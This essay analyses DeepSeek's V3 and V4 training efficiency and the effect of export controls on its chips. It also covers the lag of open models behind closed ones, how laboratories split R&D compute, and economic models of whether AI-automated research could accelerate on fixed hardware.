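DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training time of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 5.576 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covers only the final run, not earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving the model to users. According to a later paper in *Nature*, the additional training for R1 cost 294,000 dollars, excluding the cost of training V3.

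Even allowing for those omissions, V3 was cheap, but it was not far off the trend in algorithmic efficiency. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and took an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, 6.4 times as much compute. That is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, the same rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. V3 was also the better model, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

### How DeepSeek saves compute

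V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips handle faster than 16-bit ones, and its software moved data between chips while they were calculating. The V4 models of April 2026 go further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two models:

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active for each token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
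| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute by $6ND$ (FLOPs) | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and sends each token to six of them, plus one that every token uses. It activates about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5 per cent in V3.

The other large saving is in attention. An ordinary transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, and with a million tokens of context these comparisons take most of the compute. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that need less. One kind merges the stored information for every 4 tokens into a single entry, then uses only the 1,024 most relevant of the resulting 250,000 entries. The other merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough to use them all. With a million tokens of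 context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOPs per token that its predecessor V3.2 needs, and 10 per cent of the memory for stored tokens. On short texts the saving largely disappears, and V4-Pro should need more compute than V3.2 because it has more active parameters.

DeepSeek also switched most of the network to Muon, a newer optimiser that it says converges faster. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, but their combined effect shows in the smaller model, V4-Flash. Before post-training, V4-Flash scored 68.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.5 for V3.2, with about a third of the active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that it also took 40 per cent less compute to train than V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that better data account for part of the improvement.

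Some things still need size. On a test of obscure facts, V4-Flash scored 30.1 per cent and V4-Pro 55.2.

### Chips under export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and a year later the United States banned sales of the H800 to China too. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and that investigators have looked into whether the company obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

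Slow connections matter a lot for a mixture-of-experts model, because its tokens constantly travel between chips to reach their experts. To reduce the time spent waiting, DeepSeek's V4 software splits the experts into groups and sends the next group's tokens while one group calculates. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that faster connections bring little benefit once a chip has one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. Software can therefore make up for part of what the controls took away, but not for a shortage of chips.

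Sources disagree about which chips trained V4. Tom's Hardware says it was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Gizchina says that DeepSeek did not disclose the training chips and that Huawei confirmed only that its chips can run the finished model. Gizchina's account seems safer, since running a model is much easier than training it, and DeepSeek tested its software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. If V4-Pro trained at V3's speed per chip, the run would have taken roughly 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. Both figures could be quite different on other chips.

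The shortage is more obvious in serving customers. DeepSeek said at the launch that a lack of compute severely limited how many V4-Pro requests it could handle, according to Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив*, a Bulgarian report that relays Bloomberg. The company expected prices to fall once clusters of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips came into service later in 2026.

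### How close each release came to the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's table gives these scores:

| DeepSeek model | Score | A leading closed model of the time | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 129.4 |
| R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 147.3 |
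| V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.5 |

The first row makes V3 look closer to the frontier than it was, because OpenAI had already released a preview of its reasoning model o1 that September. R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the coding test WeirdML, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. Open models had earlier taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

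DeepSeek's V3.2 roughly equalled Grok 4, which xAI had released five months earlier and trained with an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, about 120 times as much compute as V3.2. Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative, and Grok 4 also looks inefficient compared with GPT-5.

DeepSeek says that V4-Pro's reasoning results fall slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the model is about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, put it about 8 months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

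The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 96 to 97 per cent on maths, close to the 96 to 100 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46 per cent against 79 on a non-public set of abstract puzzles. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. Across all nine benchmarks, CAISI rates V4-Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time.

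### Three ways to catch up

A follower can use methods that others have published. DeepSeek's attention layers derive from Google's transformer, and DeepSeek credits OpenAI in its report for a trick that caps extreme values inside the network. V4 also adopts hyper-connections, a published way of widening the path that carries information from layer to layer. DeepSeek found that the original version often made training unstable in deep networks, so it added a mathematical constraint and wrote software to keep the added training time to about 7 per cent. Making the idea work in a model of this size took engineers and chips, but once DeepSeek had published its version, the next developer could skip that step.

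Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed route. In its report on R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, using the same Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for both. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It solved 72.6 per cent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model took less compute and worked better than learning from its own attempts.

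Here DeepSeek was copying its own model. *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse it of also copying theirs without permission. The V4 report does not confirm this, which The Decoder calls unsurprising, and is vague about the sources of its training text. DeepSeek's model card lists public web data and data licensed from third parties for pretraining. The V4 report does describe distillation within the company. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as maths and coding, then trained one model to imitate all of them on text that the new model writes itself. The specialists supply a probability for every possible next token, whereas a company that distils from a rival's product normally gets only the finished text.

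The test results are consistent with the accusation but do not prove it. A model that learned mainly from another model's answers might do well on familiar questions and worse on new ones, which is the pattern CAISI found. But tuning a model to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI considers such tuning a plausible reason why open models do worse on private tests.

Cheaper hardware is the slowest way to catch up. Byrnes guesses that hardware costs fell sixfold in the roughly seven years between GPT-2 and nanochat, or about 23 per cent a year. That makes the same training run only about 8 per cent cheaper after four months, so hardware prices can't explain why a follower catches up so quickly. They matter more to universities and small companies, which may be many years behind. Export controls also largely prevent Chinese developers from getting Nvidia's newest chips,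 the cheapest source of more performance.

### Measuring the lag of open models

DeepSeek no longer always has the best open model, so broader measurements compare whichever open model leads with the frontier. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index. For January 2023 to October 2025, it had found a lag of three months and about 7 points.

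The four-month estimate depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The 8 points are also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By these measures, Epoch AI and CAISI disagree much less than the figures of four and eight months suggest.

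The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. It reported that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute used shorter tasks that test skills such as finding weaknesses in software, and simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, 32 steps in the main example. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open model it tested.

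| Source | Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, April 2026 | V4-Pro | Reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at each date | Capabilities index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
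| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |

V4-Pro did worse in the networks, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. AISI gives less weight to these results because it has few networks, and a model may stall in one because it lacks either planning ability or hacking skill.

Other measures fall in the same range. Using a different index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about 7 months behind on a visual test of furniture assembly.

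A lag of this kind measures how old a closed model the best open one has matched, not how long the newest closed model will stay ahead. AISI says that two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and that open models had yet to match them. AISI and CAISI have since tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reports. In October 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, an update that it says is faster and scores higher, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

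### Who owns the compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, is the most detailed public count and covers 500 systems. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China had 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2019, while governments and universities lost most of their former share. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, nearly a hundred times as many as the cluster that trained V3.

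These shares are approximate, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and Chinese owners disclose little. They also predate the building boom of 2026, when American technology giants were forecast to spend about 650 billion dollars on AI infrastructure and data centres, according to Investor.bg.

A university group has far less compute than even DeepSeek, which is small by these standards. Training V3 would have taken about 40 years on eight chips like those Gundlach and colleagues used for their LSTM experiments, even if the chips were as fast as H800s. Such a group can download DeepSeek's finished models, but running them takes a lot of hardware. V4-Pro's parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each, more than nine H100s can hold, so most users will pay someone else to run it.

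### Falling prices and rising bills

For those users, the price of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, gathered current and past prices for running models on benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. To separate better methods from price competition and cheaper chips, the team looked only at open models, where many companies can offer the same model, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a price drop of about 3-fold a year from better methods.

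But according to the same study, much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Prices in 2026 show both trends. The Decoder lists GPT-5.4 at 15 dollars per million output tokens and its successor GPT-5.5 at 30, while V4-Pro costs 3.48. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised prices and limited usage to cope with demand.

A price per token is a poor guide to efficiency, though. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars per task and V4-Pro 28 cents on tasks that both solved reliably, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. The difference was much smaller when CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar overall ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. So most of the price gap seems to come from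 comparing DeepSeek with the leading developers' most expensive models, whose prices also include whatever margin their makers can charge.

### Do followers converge on the leaders?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023) argue that rising efficiency has two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance from its existing budget (the performance effect). The largest owners of compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they can still reach new capabilities first.

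A simple calculation turns this into a lag. Suppose the leader always has $R$ times the follower's compute, both get new methods at the same time, and the effective compute of each grows by a factor $g$ a year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

$$\tau = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

Ho's best guess is that better methods give a 10-fold gain a year, and training compute has grown about 4-fold a year, so $g$ is about 40. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay 7.5 months behind as long as $R$ and $g$ didn't change. Lags of 4 to 8 months correspond to an $R$ of about 3 to 12. That range seems plausible for DeepSeek, since Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 is 7 times its estimate for V4-Pro.

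Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the lead to matter less over time. They argue that a leader can't push its loss below the floor in the scaling law, so its advantage can't exceed the follower's reducible loss, the amount by which the follower's loss is above that floor. Better methods keep reducing that amount even if the follower's budget never grows.

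Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a follower that trains with $10^{24}$ FLOPs reaches a reducible loss of about 0.14, and a leader with a hundred times as much compute reaches about 0.06, a gap of 0.08. If methods then improve 2.8-fold a year for both, and only the leader's compute grows, fourfold each year, the gap narrows to 0.05 after five years, even though the leader by then has about 100,000 times the follower's compute.

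This implies convergence in what models can do only if small differences in loss are unimportant, and I doubt they are. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though its loss was only about 0.03 lower. The argument also depends on everyone training models to predict the same kind of text, but leading developers now use much of their compute on reinforcement learning and on long answers. On Epoch AI's index, scores have risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If that continues, the gap in scores between two developers will stay the same as long as the ratio of their compute does, and will widen if that ratio grows.

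Pilz, Heim and Brown also have to assume that extra compute will keep producing capabilities people value, that leaders will keep outspending followers, and that new methods will reach both groups. But leaders can keep some of their methods secret. Methods whose gains grow with scale would lengthen followers' lag, while distillation would shorten it.

So far the lags fit their account better. The gap on Epoch AI's index went from about 7 points to 8, which is within the margin of error but shows no convergence. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking, which points the other way, but that result covers only one field and predates any open model released in response to the April models. Neither result tests the case that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson care about most, a developer whose budget stays small. DeepSeek's budget grew, with V4-Pro using three times as much training compute as V3 had 16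 months earlier.

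## Compute for experiments inside AI laboratories

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run. Before such a run, a developer tests new methods, makes training data and trains models that it never releases. This other work takes most of the research and development compute at the few companies for which outsiders have rough figures. The number of chips a laboratory has therefore limits how many ideas it can test, and it is unclear to what extent more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. This question matters more as AI systems take over research work, because a developer can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can build a data centre.

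### Where the compute goes

OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024. Investor documents seen by journalists put its spending at 3 billion dollars for training and 1.8 billion for inference. They also list 1 billion for research, which is one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the full amount 2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two and gets 5 billion for R&D.

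Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which would have cost between 130 million and 1.2 billion dollars at 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, given the range of cluster sizes and training times above. GPT-4o took an estimated $10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, which would cost about 11 to 57 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier. The central estimate for all the final runs together is about 500 million dollars.

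| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last three months of the year are projections. But even if GPT-4.5 cost 1.2 billion dollars, final training runs would have accounted for only about a quarter of the R&D spending.

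Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D spending on compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the models each company released:

| Company | R&D compute spending over a year | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
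| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax seems to fit this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from 5 to 51 million dollars to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12 per cent, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. If DeepSeek's share were in the same range as these three, its R&D compute for a model like V3 would have cost roughly 25 to 58 million dollars.

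These are shares of spending, not of FLOPs. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research, while staff fix failed jobs or prepare the next trial. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of FLOPs than of spending.

More recent figures don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. R&D had taken about three quarters of the spending in 2024. But OpenAI's capacity grew over the year from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million, so the capacity for R&D roughly tripled.

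Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on R&D compute and 2.7 billion on inference in 2025. According to its IPO filing, Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent of that went on serving customers and an estimated 66 per cent or more on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also says that customers want more compute than it has, so when it uses compute for experiments, it loses sales as well as paying rent.

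### Why better methods take compute to find

Small trials can exaggerate a method's value, as Alex Paino found at OpenAI, but they can also hide it. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that researchers would have wasted their time trying reasoning training or reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) on a model like GPT-2. They could have thought of both ideas while working with small models, but they needed larger ones to find out that the ideas were worth pursuing.

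A gain that grows with scale is also hard to tell from chance at small scale. Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs that grows in proportion to $C^{0.1}$. At $10^{26}$ FLOPs the gain would be 4.2, enough to save three quarters of the compute for a frontier run. But with a scaling exponent of 0.10, a gain of 1.05 lowers the reducible loss by only half a per cent, and two runs of the same method with different random seeds might differ by as much. To detect the trend, a laboratory has to tune the method and train models with it at several sizes.

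How much compute such tests need depends on how close to full size they have to be. If the final run is planned at $10^{26}$ FLOPs, a hundred trials at a thousandth of that size take $10^{25}$ FLOPs, a tenth of the final run. Ten trials at a tenth of the size take as much as the final run itself. Reinforcement learning experiments need further compute. The study by Khatri and colleagues alone took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

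### What known innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOPs of all the experiments reported in the original paper. The last column below converts some of his figures into dollars, at $2 per H100-hour. The researchers mostly used older chips and paid more.

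| Innovation | Year | FLOPs | Cost on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $20 |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $45 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | $110 |
| Flash Attention | 2022 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | $700 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | $120,000 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $135,000 |
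| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $440,000 |

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOPs to develop, because most of them are faster ways of doing the same calculation and can be checked without a full training run. Several of those still need a large cluster. One method for splitting a model across chips was tested on hardware with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 480 H100s.

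Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

His own table is less reassuring for recent years. A cap of $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, roughly GPT-2's training compute, would have allowed 13 of the 15 innovations published up to 2021, 8 of the 13 from 2022 and 2023, and none of the 8 from 2024. The result for eight H100s excludes the 2024 innovations because their papers don't give enough detail about the hardware. Among the innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOPs used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach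 $10^{24}$ FLOPs in 2028.

Most of the eight came from DeepSeek or Meta, and a developer with large clusters has little reason to economise on compute, so the same ideas might have been possible with less. But the published experiments leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. The transformer's 45 dollars covers training the models in one successful paper, but not any other designs that researchers tried and dropped.

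### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. Suppose research effort $F$ depends on research compute $K$ and the number of researchers $L$ as follows:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. If $\sigma$ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If $\sigma$ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, and economists call them substitutes. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

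Take a laboratory with $K = L = 1$ and equal weights, so that its research effort is 1. It hires ten times as many equally good researchers but gets no more chips:

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | unlimited |

For $\sigma = 0.5$, the new staff nearly double the research effort, but adding a further 990 times as many people increases it very little, because they all wait for the same chips. For $\sigma = 2.58$, the added staff can use their time to design better experiments and choose more carefully which ones to run.

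Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible should shift towards compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the shift should be larger if compute can easily replace people. In the formula above, the cheapest mix satisfies

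$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of a FLOP. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of $\sigma$. It came out at 2.58, which means that whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the companies used about six times as much research compute per employee. By this estimate, researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

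The second version of the model counts experiments instead of FLOPs. As frontier models grow, a useful test needs more compute, so Whitfill and Wu replaced $K$ with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor $x$ accounts for smaller tests. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model, $x$ is 1,000. This version gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

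The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies bought far more FLOPs per employee as FLOPs became cheaper, which looks like substitution. But they did not replace near-frontier experiments with staff even as those experiments became more expensive, which looks like a fixed need for both when the model counts experiments instead of FLOPs.

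The second result is weak evidence because the data contain no direct measurements of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of experiments each company could run constant. Once the regression adjusts for training compute, headcount is the only part of $K/L$ that can still vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore reflects how staff numbers moved with relative prices, and can't show how companies traded experiments against staff.

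The first result is also shaky, because it depends on 27 yearly observations and on staff numbers that include salespeople and managers. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, $\sigma$ fell to 0.89. They describe the robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means complements rather than substitutes. With only the data from 2020 onwards, $\sigma$ was 1.49, with a margin of error that easily includes 1. The study makes clear what one would need to measure, but its estimates hardly settle the answer.

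### Could AI research speed itself up on fixed hardware?

Suppose a developer builds an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. The developer runs many copies of it, which find more efficient algorithms. Those algorithms let the developer run more copies, or smarter ones, on the same chips, and these find further improvements. Supporters of this argument think the loop could accelerate so much that many years of progress would happen in one, without new chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

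Whitfill and Wu describe the loop with the equation

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it improves, and $\theta$ a constant. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Once AI does most of the research, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, because better algorithms allow more copies.

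If $\sigma$ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to $A$, and progress accelerates without limit if $\phi + \lambda > 1$. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of $A$ takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 8 months, infinitely many would fit into just over five years. In practice, progress would accelerate until it hit some limit outside the model. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows down. Ho's survey for Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below the equivalent threshold.

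If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires $\phi > 1$, but a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough to set one off under that condition, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. AI researchers could still speed up research. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$, an unlimited number of them would double research effort, but only once.

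One reply is that AI systems doing research may be better than humans at learning from small experiments. In the second version of the model, this would raise $x$, and a steadily rising $x$ would loosen the limit. Better algorithms alone would not loosen it, because they make the experiments and the frontier models more efficient by the same factor, so the number of frontier-scale tests a cluster can run stays the same.

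Ho raises a different problem, about training compute rather than experiments. If most past efficiency gains came from using the transformer and the Chinchilla rule at ever larger compute budgets, then studies that credit those gains to research effort overstate what research can achieve on fixed hardware. But several of the same studies assumed that efficiency improves about threefold a year, and Ho's estimate of tenfold would make the returns to research look several times higher.

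Ho sees two ways around the limit on training compute. AI researchers might find new methods that bring large gains at existing budgets, though he asks why humans haven't found them already if they exist. Or they might improve the data, for example by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning. He notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. On balance he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year.

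Forethought draws a less definite conclusion from the same evidence. It calculated slower progress for a constant budget, with compute needs halving every 13 months, which is a reason to expect less from research on fixed hardware. But if each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, progress at past budgets is a poor guide to what researchers could find at larger ones. If a software explosion started with training runs of $10^{32}$ FLOPs, there might be many methods to discover that bring no benefit at $10^{27}$.

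### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of AI capabilities would keep rising without more human researchers or training compute. This is a weaker condition than an explosion, and it doesn't require AI to do all the research. Even full automation might not be enough if ideas quickly become harder to find.

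Their basic condition uses ordinary elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In this formula $C$ stands for the capabilities of AI models, not compute. The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, and is usually well below 1 in other industries. The product is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make models more capable ($\varepsilon_{C,A}$) and more capable models find new algorithms faster ($\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$). If either effect is weak, the product is small.

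Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, productivity would double at that rate, but it would have to triple to meet the threshold. So the loop does not yet seem to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

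They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest input is probably the 9 per cent. An engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily get twice as many research results, since the experiments still need chips. The figure could also fall if AI labour becomes plentiful while experiment compute does not. *Recursive Self-Improvement* treats a shortage of experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with a lack of human judgement, data, inference compute or training compute. AI might also improve quickly at AI research without getting much better at other work, and the effect on the wider economy would then be smaller. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of when AI labour can replace human researchers, explicitly excludes the limits imposed by training and experiment compute.

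Laboratories could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a few numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask each laboratory to report how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of its technical advances AI produced. Only the laboratories have reliable figures for these.

### What a cap on compute would do

Some proposals to slow AI development would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement with a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOPs. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms, although they acknowledge that this would be controversial.

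At that rate, a capability that now takes $10^{26}$ FLOPs would fit under the cap after about four years. Forethought argues that a cap would hold for longer if most gains depend on scale, because researchers who can't increase their budgets miss much of the benefit of new methods. If the compute required halved every 13 months instead, the same capability would take about seven years to fit under the cap, and there would be less need to restrict research.

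This is compatible with Barnett's finding that small compute budgets are enough for many innovations. Researchers under a tight compute cap could still have invented the transformer, but they could not have used it at the budgets where it brought its largest gains. Barnett counted innovations without weighting them by value, and leaves that for later work.

The seven years are only a rough guide. The switch to the transformer contributed most to the 13-month figure, so progress would be slower in a period without such a switch. But the figure doesn't include gains from better data and reinforcement learning, and a cap on training runs doesn't limit how long a reasoning model can run before it answers. Models trained before the cap could also be used to train new ones through distillation.

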